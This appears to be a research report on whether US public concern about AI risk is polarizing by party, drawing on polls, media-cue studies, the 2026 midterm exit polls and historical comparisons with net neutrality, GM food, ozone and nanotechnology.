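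Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives consumed was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change. It had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which presumably come from religion and upbringing. The same comparison for AI would help show whether a partisan gap comes from party cues or from values people already held.

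### How far a party label moves opinion

Experiments with invented news items often find that partisans readily adopt their leaders' positions. Real articles also contain much other information, so *The Effect of Real-News Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) compared versions of 70 published articles about policy proposals with and without their party cues. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. One article containing a party cue about AI will therefore probably change very few minds. Hundreds of such articles over several years could have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test that.

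Real articles might have less effect partly because they give detail about the policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. A story that explains what a frontier AI bill requires should therefore divide readers less than one that reports only who supports the bill.

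Party labels also matter more on some issues than on others. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) compared messages from different sources in nine experiments on subjects such as climate change, the rise of China and the use of force. Almost any message, even one from an unnamed expert, could shift opinion on issues where the parties were not far apart, but only messages with a party label made a difference where the parties were deeply divided. If unlabelled warnings about AI from scientists stop persuading people, that could be a sign of sorting.

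Brodeur, Cook and Valenta showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment, with no party labels (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025). The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. The effects were similar whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the messages. One would expect messages without party labels to change opinions before an issue has sorted along party lines, though people might respond differently to messages about losing control of AI.

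Most recent experiments on AI have not varied which party backs a policy. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about misconceptions they held. ChatGPT persuaded them 28% less when the researchers first told them it was biased against their party. People can evidently come to see an AI system as partisan, but this is little evidence of how they would respond to party labels on AI laws. In another experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* and run from August to November 2026, researchers asked people to think about their own identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 among organizations that deal with AI's consequences.

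Mitts and Raviv's *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (2024) is the closest study of this question. They analysed American coverage of AI and how elites cue the public about it, then ran an experiment on how coverage affects support for regulation. But their work predates Trump's return to office and his campaign against state AI laws, so readers' reactions may have changed since.

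Researchers could test the effect of partisan cues directly and cheaply. They could describe a rule on incident reporting to everyone in the same words, then randomly assign people to be told that Trump opposes it, that Democratic leaders support it, or neither. If 70% of Republicans supported the rule with no cue and 60% supported it when told that Democratic leaders did, the out-party cue would have lowered support by 10 percentage points. The test gets harder to interpret each year because more people in the group given no cue already know where Trump stands.

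### Left and right outlets worry about different things

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on AI coverage by political leaning. The study collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, including 7,893 from 69 American outlets. It took each outlet's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. A language model summarized the harms in each article and assigned them to seven categories of risk. On 300 harms that people had also classified, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

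These are the shares of articles from each group of outlets that covered the four risks with published breakdowns. An article could cover several.

| Risk | Left | Right | Difference (left minus right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% | +11.0 |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% | −6.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% | −11.2 |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | +0.8 |

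Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, but the two sides focused on different victims. Outlets on the right complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour. Outlets on the left reported on mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. On malicious use, the right feared that the government would make AI "woke", while the left feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda.

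Left-leaning and right-leaning editors could both endorse a headline calling for action against biased AI, even if they disagreed about what the bias was. Anyone who counted only how often outlets mentioned a risk would miss that disagreement and conclude that the outlets agreed.

Allaham and colleagues found no politicized language in coverage of AI safety failures, the category that includes loss of control. In their examples, right-leaning outlets took the more dramatic view, writing about machines that might destroy humanity or escape its control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with flimsy safeguards. The researchers did not count how often each theme appeared, but the examples don't fit the idea that the left fears advanced AI and the right dismisses the danger.

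The sample has serious weaknesses. Only 5.8% of the American articles, about 460, came from outlets rated as right-leaning, compared with 53% from the centre-left. Across all six countries, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls. The study also stops just before the 2024 election, so it is best used as a baseline for later coverage. It measures which harms outlets described, so it cannot show how often they reported a politician's position.

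Earlier work fits this picture of different worries without a settled party line. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in three states. They argue that early AI policy attracted both parties partly because it had no established partisan cues, and that agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties. They cite research finding that left-leaning outlets tended to stress the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning outlets promoted its security benefits and warned about its abuse by foreign governments. News coverage can therefore connect AI to an existing partisan dispute before any politician has taken a position on it. The legislators' answers are only suggestive, since about 2% of those invited responded.

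*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyzes text on a much larger scale, using millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. It identifies whether to speed up or slow down AI development as one of three main debates about the technology. That debate is very close to the direction that a count of partisan cues would record, but the count would also require matching the paper's topics to the politicians on each side.

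### Cable news, and conservatives who attack the industry

No comparable study of AI coverage on Fox News, MSNBC (which became MS NOW in November 2025) and CNN seems to exist. Research on their general coverage indicates what to watch for. According to *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), Fox focused more on reinforcing its own side than on the other party, whatever the topic and whoever was president. MSNBC and CNN varied their approach by topic and shifted sharply when the presidency changed hands. Fox also used more inflammatory language than the other two on most topics.

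These habits could easily produce a false signal. If MS NOW's coverage of AI became more partisan after January 2025, its coverage of many other subjects presumably did too, because Trump had replaced Biden. Researchers would need to compare the channel's coverage of AI with its coverage of other subjects before concluding that AI itself had become more partisan.

Not all conservative media repeat the president's position. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has used his programme *War Room* to attack AI companies, and he opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. In October 2025 he and Glenn Beck, another conservative broadcaster, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also conservative, mocked the AI industry's largest super PAC network in a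 headline.

Regular listeners to Steve Bannon's *War Room* hear that a good conservative should distrust AI companies, while Trump courts those companies' executives. Bannon's audience is much smaller than the president's, and his dissent may fade if Republicans in Congress unite behind Trump. For now, it is good evidence against a simple division between worried liberals and relaxed conservatives. Counting only cues from elected politicians would miss Bannon, who holds no office, just as it would have missed Rush Limbaugh when he attacked climate science on the radio in the 1990s.

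### Coding two reports on AI polls

Two news reports from 2026 show how much depends on the counting rules: the Associated Press's account of its own poll with NORC, as the Los Angeles Times published it, and the opening of The Washington Times (2026), a 19 May report on the reputations of AI companies.

| Report | Republican cues | Democratic cues |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Trump opposes slowing AI down; a voter says that he opposes regulation | None |
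| The Washington Times, strict rule | None | None |
| The Washington Times, loose rule | The new administration favours deregulation | An earlier administration introduced oversight |

The second cue in the Associated Press report comes from a Utah science teacher who is frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation. A strict coder might not count it because she is not a reporter or a politician. The report also mentions that most adults disapprove of how Trump handles AI, but that statement doesn't give his position. The report mentions no Democratic politician, and the only people it describes as calling for a slowdown are leaders of AI companies, so a Democratic reader learns what Trump thinks but gets no cue from their own party.

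The Washington Times mentions the partisan gap in trust alongside the policies of "a new presidential administration" that has reversed earlier oversight. Readers know which presidents this means, but a computer program that searched for politicians' names would find none and score the passage as free of cues.

Two reports are too few to represent AI coverage, and a poll story is more likely than most to mention the parties. Newspapers across the country reprint Associated Press reports, but a count of distinct articles would include this one only once, even though its cue about Trump may have reached far more people than anything The Washington Times wrote that day.

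### Tracking what members of Congress say

Speeches are easier to collect than news. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) used the Congressional Record to count how often each party gave floor speeches on climate change from 1996 to 2015, and used a computer model to group the words each party tended to use. Members' attention to the issue rose and fell with news stories and outside events. Someone could easily repeat this for AI. Chueri and Törnberg have already collected speeches from Congress.

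A speech becomes a cue only when voters hear about it. The same is true of the posts and press releases by possible Democratic candidates that Upswing counts. Speeches may still give earlier warning than news reports, because members can start repeating a party message before journalists notice it.

### What a usable count would need

The simplest summary would compare the direction of each party's cues:

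cue gap = % of Democratic cues favouring tighter restrictions − % of Republican cues favouring them

Suppose a month of news contains 40 Democratic cues, of which 34 favour tighter restrictions, and 60 Republican cues, of which 15 favour them. The shares are 85% and 25%, so the cue gap is +60 points. Now suppose that 40 of the Republican cues come from Trump and all of them oppose restrictions. Of the other 20, 15 (75%) favour restrictions, so the gap without Trump is +10 points. The first figure matters because voters may still follow the president. But the second would show that other Republicans had not yet joined him in opposing restrictions, which a single figure for all Republicans would hide.

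The count of partisan cues should separate loss of control, jobs, data centres and preemption, and record the number of cues per hundred stories. If a 60-point gap were based on only three cues a month, almost nobody would see those cues.

If only 50 sentences in 1,000 contain a partisan cue, a program that never detected one would be useless despite being right 95% of the time. Researchers should therefore report what share of the cues a program finds and what share of its detections are correct. They should also test it on phrases such as "the administration".

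A policy's name may also carry a party label by itself, an idea that McConnell (2022) tested in an experiment with 1,203 rural westerners in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*. Trump's order that agencies call AI "Super Intelligence" could give the names for AI such labels. If conservative outlets adopt his term and others keep saying "AI", audiences will be able to tell which side a story is on from the term it uses, even when it quotes no politician.

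## Have voters' views of AI risk begun to sort?

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, the reverse of 2023. The gap on general worry is still small, but it exceeds 20 points on some questions about how fast AI is developing and who should regulate it. The parties barely differ on keeping AI under human control.

### The parties change places

The longest series comes from the polling organization Pew Research Center (2026). Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the shares who were more concerned, with independents counted under the party they lean towards:

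| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 | 37% |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 | 38% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 | 52% |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 | 51% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 | 52% |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. The public became more alarmed without sorting by party, as it had after the Three Mile Island accident. From 2023 to 2026, the share of the public that was concerned stayed between 50% and 52%, but the gap between the parties moved by 20 points, much as it would if voters sorted by party while overall opinion held steady.

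The other two answers show no sign of polarization. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults who were equally concerned and excited went from 36% to 37%, and the share who were more excited went from 10% to 9%. Most Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned became equally concerned and excited, a group that grew from 31% to 40% of the party. Only 10% of Republicans are more excited than concerned, so they are ambivalent about AI rather than keen on it.

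Opinion moved most at the ends of the political spectrum. The share of liberal Democrats who were concerned rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while the concerned share of conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. The views of other Democrats and Republicans did not change significantly. This fits sorting, because people with strong ideological views tend to follow politics closely and so hear party cues first. If events had simply made AI look more dangerous, moderates should have grown more worried too, and conservatives should not have grown less worried. But the pattern doesn't show whether people were following their own party's leaders or reacting against the other party's.

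A gap of 7 points is probably not due to chance, since these surveys interview thousands of people, but it is below the 10-point threshold for a lasting divide. A gap above that threshold can also disappear. In three consecutive earlier surveys, Republicans were 13 or 14 points more worried than Democrats, but the difference was gone two years later.

### Jobs and the reputations of AI companies

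The partisan gap on jobs reversed even faster. In 2024, 58% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026 the shares were 75% and 68%, according to Pew Research Center. Democrats went from 12 points less likely than Republicans to expect job losses to 7 points more likely.

Nearly all of the change this time came from Democrats, and the national total rose from 64% to 71%. Some of that may be a reasonable response to more capable AI systems. But Republicans' answers hardly changed over the same two years, so new information alone can't explain the reversal. There was a similar difference in the 2026 Axios Harris poll, in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own careers and wages, according to the Washington Times.

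The same poll suggests that party now affects how people see the companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also scored higher among Republicans. X and TikTok are best known as social networks, so part of this shift probably reflects views of big technology companies and their relations with Trump rather than views of AI.

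Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute may have made Republicans like Anthropic less and Democrats like it more, cancelling the partisan gap seen for other AI companies. Or most people may have had no view of the company. The poll included Anthropic for the first time in 2026, so there is no earlier score to compare.

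### The gap depends on which risk

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. This 22-point gap is three times the gap on general concern, though majorities of both parties gave the same answer.

The poll also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults called human control of AI extremely or very important, with similar shares in both parties. Democrats and Republicans also gave similar weight to protecting workers and to promoting innovation. The environment mattered more to Democrats, while economic growth and competition with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans.

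Regulation divides voters more. For an October poll reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), pollsters asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the federal government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. They also asked about building more data centres. University of Massachusetts researchers surveyed 1,000 adults nationally about data centres in August and described the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers competition and draws on 3,488 interviews from June.

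| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose more data centres (Georgia) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 79% | 47% | +32 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | Talking Points Memo | 76% | 52% | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 82% | 61% | +21 |
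| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries | Pew Research Center | 60% | 45% | +15 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Pew Research Center | 75% | 68% | +7 |
| Human control should be a high priority | Labow | Similar shares | Similar shares | Small |
| Highly important that the US leads in AI | Pew Research Center | 34% | 54% | −20 |

Partisan gaps are widest on data centres, yet about half of Republicans oppose them. When the Massachusetts researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28% mentioned harm to the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life. Democrats and Republicans have disagreed about the environment for decades, so part of the gap on data centres may come from that older disagreement. Republicans as well as Democrats worry about noise and electricity bills, which would explain why so many Republicans disagree with Trump about data centres.

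Georgia's figures can't be treated as national ones, because the state had a competitive election for governor in which data centres were an issue, and its voters had probably heard more about them than most Americans. The wording of the regulation question may have raised support in both parties, since the only alternative it offered was to trust the companies.

Only 30% of Republicans think that China is more advanced in AI, compared with 43% of Democrats, so greater fear that China is ahead does not explain the partisan gap on leading the world in AI. Republicans seem to care more about leading, regardless of who they think is ahead now. Age may account for some of the gap, since 56% of people aged 65 or over consider American leadership highly important, compared with only 26% of those under 30.

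There is less evidence on whether views of human extinction differ by party. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll from September in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Goddard doesn't break that answer down by party. The total is consistent with a large gap between the parties or none. If the parties were the same size, for example, it could come from 73% of one and 53% of the other, or from 63% of each.

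The same respondents were split on whether to slow down AI development and risk falling behind other countries. Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the American lead. A Republican and a Democrat may therefore both believe that AI could kill everyone but disagree about how much economic or military advantage to give up to prevent it.

### Beliefs about who wins and loses

Voters may also divide over AI because they disagree about how it affects the economy. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* tested this by surveying 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who they thought would gain and who would lose from AI. It then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers without requiring the groups to be defined in advance.

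A significant portion of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills instead of complementing them. People with these beliefs were more likely to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. The beliefs also divided voters along existing party lines.

This looks like the process O'Brian describes, in which opinions on a new subject are linked to older ones before politicians make use of them. But a one-time survey can't establish which came first. Someone might support a left-wing party because they expect employers to replace workers whenever they can, or they might expect this because left-wing politicians keep saying so. The sample also includes Canadians, whose parties and leaders have had different arguments about AI.

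If voters hold these beliefs without prompting from politicians, worry about jobs could still become much more divided by party. A Democratic candidate who promises to slow layoffs would be appealing to a view many voters already hold. Retraining would be harder to sell to the people most worried about AI, although the parties might agree on it more easily.

### What the November exit polls can show

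Many voters said that AI affected their choice in the midterms. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the question as covering both AI and data centres. A voter who answered "crucial" might have been thinking of electricity prices, lost jobs or a machine that escapes human control.

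CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most people who opposed having a data centre in their community backed Democratic candidates. It also found that most Republicans opposed having one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

Democrats could hardly avoid leading among opponents of data centres in such an election. They won women by 19 points and men by 2, according to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026), which implies a lead of roughly 10 points overall. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters opposed a local data centre. If the other 24% favoured Republicans by 20 points, opponents would have to favour Democrats by about 20 points to produce the national result, and half of that lead would simply match the Democrats' lead among all voters.

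Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that voters preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration, so AI was not the only subject that seemed to help the party.

Voters who worry about AI also differ from other voters in ways that affect how they vote. The Los Angeles Times reported that people under 30 are more likely than those over 60 to worry about how fast AI is developing. About seven in ten voters under 30 supported a Democrat for the House, and about six in ten said one reason for their vote was to oppose Trump, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). Many of these young voters would have voted Democratic even if no candidate had mentioned AI.

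People can also call an issue crucial after choosing a candidate for other reasons. An exit poll lets a voter call several issues crucial, but an NBC poll in October made people name one, and only 3% named data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports building data centres, argues that the low figure is misleading because voters who named the cost of living were partly worried about electricity bills. That is plausible, but it makes it even harder to tell what concerned people who voted "about data centres".

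The campaign results are also inconclusive. Reason notes that Democrats who mentioned data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It explains that Republican candidates had turned against data centres as well, which left Democrats with little to set them apart on the issue. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to try the message.

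Local ballot measures are a cleaner test of opinion because people voted on data centres without choosing a party. Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 contests, from Maine to California. The measures also passed in Republican areas, which fits the finding that opposition crosses party lines. Opponents were presumably already organized in the places that held these votes, so the count exaggerates how unpopular data centres are elsewhere.

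Exit polls from different broadcasters may also use the same interviews, so similar numbers from two outlets may not be independent evidence. The figures in NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) came from one large poll that the firm SSRS conducted for several news organizations.

A better test would compare 2024 Trump voters who worry about AI with those who do not, matching the two groups on age, income and opinion of Trump's record. If the worried voters were still much more likely to choose a Democrat in 2026, their worry about AI would be a believable cause.

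### Is the gap only about Trump?

Voters may be wary of whatever happens in the country while the other party runs it, and the timing fits this explanation well. Republicans were the more worried party in all four yearly surveys under Biden. The two parties were equally worried five months after Trump returned to office, and Democrats were more worried a year after that.

Answers to questions about government are especially likely to reflect feelings about the president. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Few respondents can have known much about either side's AI laws, so they were probably answering based on their opinions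 of Trump and the European Union.

But dislike of Trump doesn't fully explain the partisan divide. Moderate and conservative Democrats mostly disapprove of him too, yet their concern about AI has not changed significantly since 2023. Republican concern had already begun to fall in 2024, though only by 4 points. In 2022 and 2023, under Biden, Democratic local officials were already more in favour of regulating AI than Republican ones, as they are now. If Republicans simply adopted Trump's opinions, far fewer of them would oppose data centres.

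Trump's return to office probably accounts for much of the change since 2024. That would still be sorting, though it may last only while he is president. Voters tend to rate the economy more favorably when their own party holds the presidency, and they may come to judge AI the same way.

### Is it the wording?

The question stayed the same, so differences in wording can't explain why the parties changed places on general concern. People may have understood the question differently, since "artificial intelligence" could have suggested facial recognition or video recommendation software in 2021 and more likely meant chatbots by 2026. But this would explain the switch only if the new meaning worried Democrats while reassuring Republicans, and the gap was still −13 in the 2023 survey, when most people had already heard of ChatGPT.

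Wording helps explain why the partisan gap is much larger on some questions than on others. Asking whether AI is moving "too fast" comes close to asking whether somebody should slow it down, which Trump has refused to do. One Republican interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, a 62-year-old woman in Albuquerque, said that she had "all the normal concerns" about AI but that its speed didn't bother her. Her view would widen the gap on the speed question, even though she is not relaxed about the technology.

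The agreement on human control also needs careful interpretation. Respondents rated its importance without having to trade it off against anything else, so they could rate everything highly, much as senators with different views could all vote for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Still, the parties diverged on the same kind of question about the environment and about competition, so the format could have revealed a large disagreement over human control if one had existed.

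A better question would include a tradeoff. Pollsters could ask whether developers should have to prove that people can control a model before releasing it, even if that let Chinese companies get ahead. If 80% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans still said yes, the agreement would be strong. If Republican support fell to 45%, the 35-point gap would show that voters disagree by party about how much to give up for safety, which the present question doesn't measure.

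### Did people change parties instead?

The gap could have moved without anyone changing their mind about AI. In 2023, 46 of every 100 Democrats and 59 of every 100 Republicans were mainly concerned. If, starting with 100 people in each party, ten concerned Republicans became Democrats and ten Democrats who were not mainly concerned became Republicans, 56 Democrats and 49 Republicans would be mainly concerned, matching the shares recorded in 2026.

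That is very unlikely, because it would require one in ten people in each party to leave it within three years, all moving in the direction that matched their view of AI. People change parties for many reasons, so moves by those who are concerned about AI and those who aren't would partly cancel out.

The sizes of the parties also changed too early to explain most of the shift in the gap in concern about AI. According to the Republican polling firm Public Opinion Strategies' *2026 Midterm Elections Overview* (2026), registered voters went from 43% Democratic and 37% Republican in 2020 to 41% and 42% in 2024. During most of that period the gap moved by 5 points, from −14 to −9. Between 2024 and March 2026 it moved by 16 points, while the Democrats gained one point and the Republicans none.

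Totals can stay stable while people move in both directions. Many voters did swing to the Democrats in November 2026, but that was five months after the last survey on concern about AI, and voting for a party once is different from identifying with it. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who account for most of the change, are also the least likely to switch parties.

Anderson and Bishop describe a panel whose members agree to take surveys regularly, so researchers could test this directly by grouping members by the party they named in 2023 and comparing the same people's answers in 2026. If the gap between the groups still moved by nearly 20 points, that would mean people had changed their minds about AI without changing party. The data could also show whether those who changed their minds had approved of Trump beforehand, which would help separate his influence from the party's.

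## How often do such signals mislead, and how should they be combined?

Signs that an issue is sorting along party lines mislead often enough that no single one is strong evidence. Officials split by party over net neutrality for more than a decade, while most voters in both parties agreed with each other. Voters did not split by party over genetically modified food, ozone-depleting chemicals or nanotechnology either, although Congress came close to a party-line vote on one of them.

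### Net neutrality: officials divide, voters mostly agree

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking sites or charging some of them for faster delivery. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why net neutrality hasn't always been a partisan issue* traces a similar idea to 2004 and Michael Powell, then the Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell favored an open internet but later warned that "net neutrality" would lead to government involvement.

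Congress had begun to divide over net neutrality by 2006. That April, four Democrats on a House committee joined the Republicans to defeat a net neutrality amendment 34–22 (Mark, 2006, *GOP Gets Its Way on Net Neutrality*). The full House rejected one in June, largely along party lines according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on June 8th*. The Senate Commerce Committee then tied 11–11, with ten Democrats and one Republican in favour and eleven Republicans against (Internet News, *Senate Panel Kills Net Neutrality*). The party difference score was 91.7, but the committee was so small that one senator could change the score by 8 to 10 points.

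In December 2010 the FCC's three Democrats adopted net neutrality rules over the votes of its two Republicans. On 8 April 2011 the House voted to cancel the rules. ProPublica's *House Vote 252* records Republicans voting 234–2 in favour and Democrats 177–6 against, a score of 95.9. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the White House had threatened a veto.

Donations followed the same lines. MapLight (2011), which tracks political donations, found that groups backing the cancellation had given an average of $27,296 to members who voted for it and $3,238 to members who voted against it. In 2018, after Trump's FCC had repealed a later set of rules, the Senate voted 52–47 to restore them. Three Republicans joined the Democrats, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2018), which gives the vote a score of 94.

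By then all the signals from politicians and donors had appeared. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, surveyed registered voters three times:

| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Oppose repealing net neutrality | 89% | 75% | +14 |
| 2018 | Oppose repealing net neutrality | 90% | 82% | +8 |
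| Early 2022 | Support reinstating net neutrality | 82% | 65% | +17 |

The first two rows come from two Program for Public Consultation reports, *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* and *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists*. The gap fell below 10 points in the second survey, so it did not last by the test used for climate change. But the 17-point gap in 2022 was wider than the 12-point gap in 2001, when the lasting divide on climate began. Net neutrality is therefore best described as an issue on which voters only partly followed their leaders.

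The surveys may also understate the divide. Respondents were briefed on the rules and saw arguments for and against before giving an opinion, and people rely less on party cues when they have information about a policy. Voters who had heard only that Trump's FCC wanted the repeal might have split more sharply by party.

Two things probably held back partisan sorting on net neutrality. First, Republicans did not find their own leaders' case very convincing. In 2022, the Program for Public Consultation found that 46% of them were persuaded that the rules stifled innovation and slowed the internet, while 74% were persuaded that providers had taken advantage of customers since the repeal. Second, few voters were paying attention. The Washington Times (2018) called net neutrality a "progressive niche issue" on the day of the Senate vote.

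### Genetically modified food: a divided Congress and an undivided public

Voters showed no clear party divide over genetically modified (GM) food, at least while pollsters were measuring it closely. Pew Research Center found no statistically significant difference between Republicans and Democrats on whether it was safe to eat. According to Agri-Pulse (2015), a farming news service, the survey took place in August 2014 and included 737 Republicans and 959 Democrats, counting people who leaned towards a party. A survey of that size could miss a gap of 4 or 5 points but would probably detect one of 10.

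Two years later, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food, according to Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights*. How much people cared about the subject predicted their opinion better than party did. Of those who cared deeply, 75% thought GM food was worse for health, compared with 17% of those who cared little or not at all. In each party, 16% cared deeply.

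The House had meanwhile split over a bill from the Republican Mike Pompeo to stop states from requiring labels on GM food. ProPublica's *House Vote 462* shows that on 23 July 2015 Republicans voted 230–12 in favour and Democrats 138–45 against, a score of 70.5. The parties split even more sharply over an amendment to protect the power of Native American tribes to restrict GM crops, described in The Hagstrom Report's *House passes Pompeo bill* (2015). By ProPublica's count, Democrats supported it 175–8 and Republicans opposed it 219–21, a score of 86.9. Interest groups also took sides. The League of Conservation Voters attacked the bill in its *2015 Scorecard Vote* (2015) as a threat to consumer choice and the environment.

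Much of the disagreement in Congress disappeared within a year. The leaders of the Senate agriculture committee, a Republican and a Democrat, wrote a compromise that still overrode state labelling laws but required companies nationwide to disclose GM ingredients. The House passed it 306–117 two weeks after Vermont's labelling law took effect, with 81 Democrats and 36 Republicans voting against it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law Preempted, Only Two Weeks After Going Into Effect* (2016).

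Agri-Pulse (2016) reported that most members of both parties voted for it, so the score was below 50. Half of Senate Democrats still voted no, according to Fruit Growers News (2016).

The score on GM labelling thus fell by at least 20 points because the terms of the bill had changed. An AI preemption bill that offers Democrats federal duties in exchange could likewise score far lower than one that only blocks state laws.

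Party leaders eventually took opposite positions. The Republican platform of July 2016 opposed mandatory labelling, and President Obama signed the disclosure law later that month. Pew's survey had ended in early June, so it can't show whether voters noticed. Neither party has a clear advantage yet on food safety in general. In 2026 KFF, a health research organization, found that 31% of voters trusted Democrats more on food additives and pesticides, 27% trusted Republicans more, and 31% trusted neither. By then the Trump administration had made additives one of its causes.

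### Ozone and nanotechnology: few signals to begin with

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers bought advertisements defending their products, so one side had industry funding early on. But no president or party platform made the issue partisan. Ronald Reagan's administration helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, and the Senate approved it 83–0 the following March.

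That vote was better evidence of agreement than the Senate's 95–0 vote on climate in 1997, because the treaty obliged the country to cut CFC production. Some Republicans objected later, including Tom DeLay, a member of the House leadership, who tried and failed to repeal the ban in 1995.

The ozone dispute had advantages that few others have. Scientists discovered a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the main danger was skin cancer, DuPont, the largest producer, could sell substitutes, and consumers gave up very little. Polls on CFCs by party seem scarce, though, so the lack of a partisan gap in public opinion is partly inferred from the lack of a partisan fight.

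Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials measured in billionths of a metre, raised fears of toxic particles and, more speculatively, of self-replicating machines. The House passed a research bill 405–19 in May 2003, and George W. Bush signed the final law that December. The law mostly funded research, so members risked little by supporting it.

Most Americans told pollsters in those years that they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so opinion on it may never have had a chance to sort along party lines. In a 2009 experiment led by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, people with different cultural values held similar views of nanotechnology, but their views diverged after they read about its risks and benefits.

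The dates for the four disputes follow. The first signal is narrower than the one used for the sorted disputes, because a president who takes a side that nobody opposes, as Reagan did on ozone, doesn't divide the parties.

| Signal | GM food | Ozone | Nanotechnology | Net neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents or platforms take opposite sides | July 2016, after the polls | None | None | By April 2011 |
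| Party cues in the news | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted; reports of party votes from 2006 |
| One-sided money | 2012 (California ballot measure) | 1970s (advertising) | No clear date | By April 2011 |
| First party-line vote | None; 86.9 in July 2015 | None among the major votes | None on the main bill | June 2006, in committee; April 2011, on the floor |
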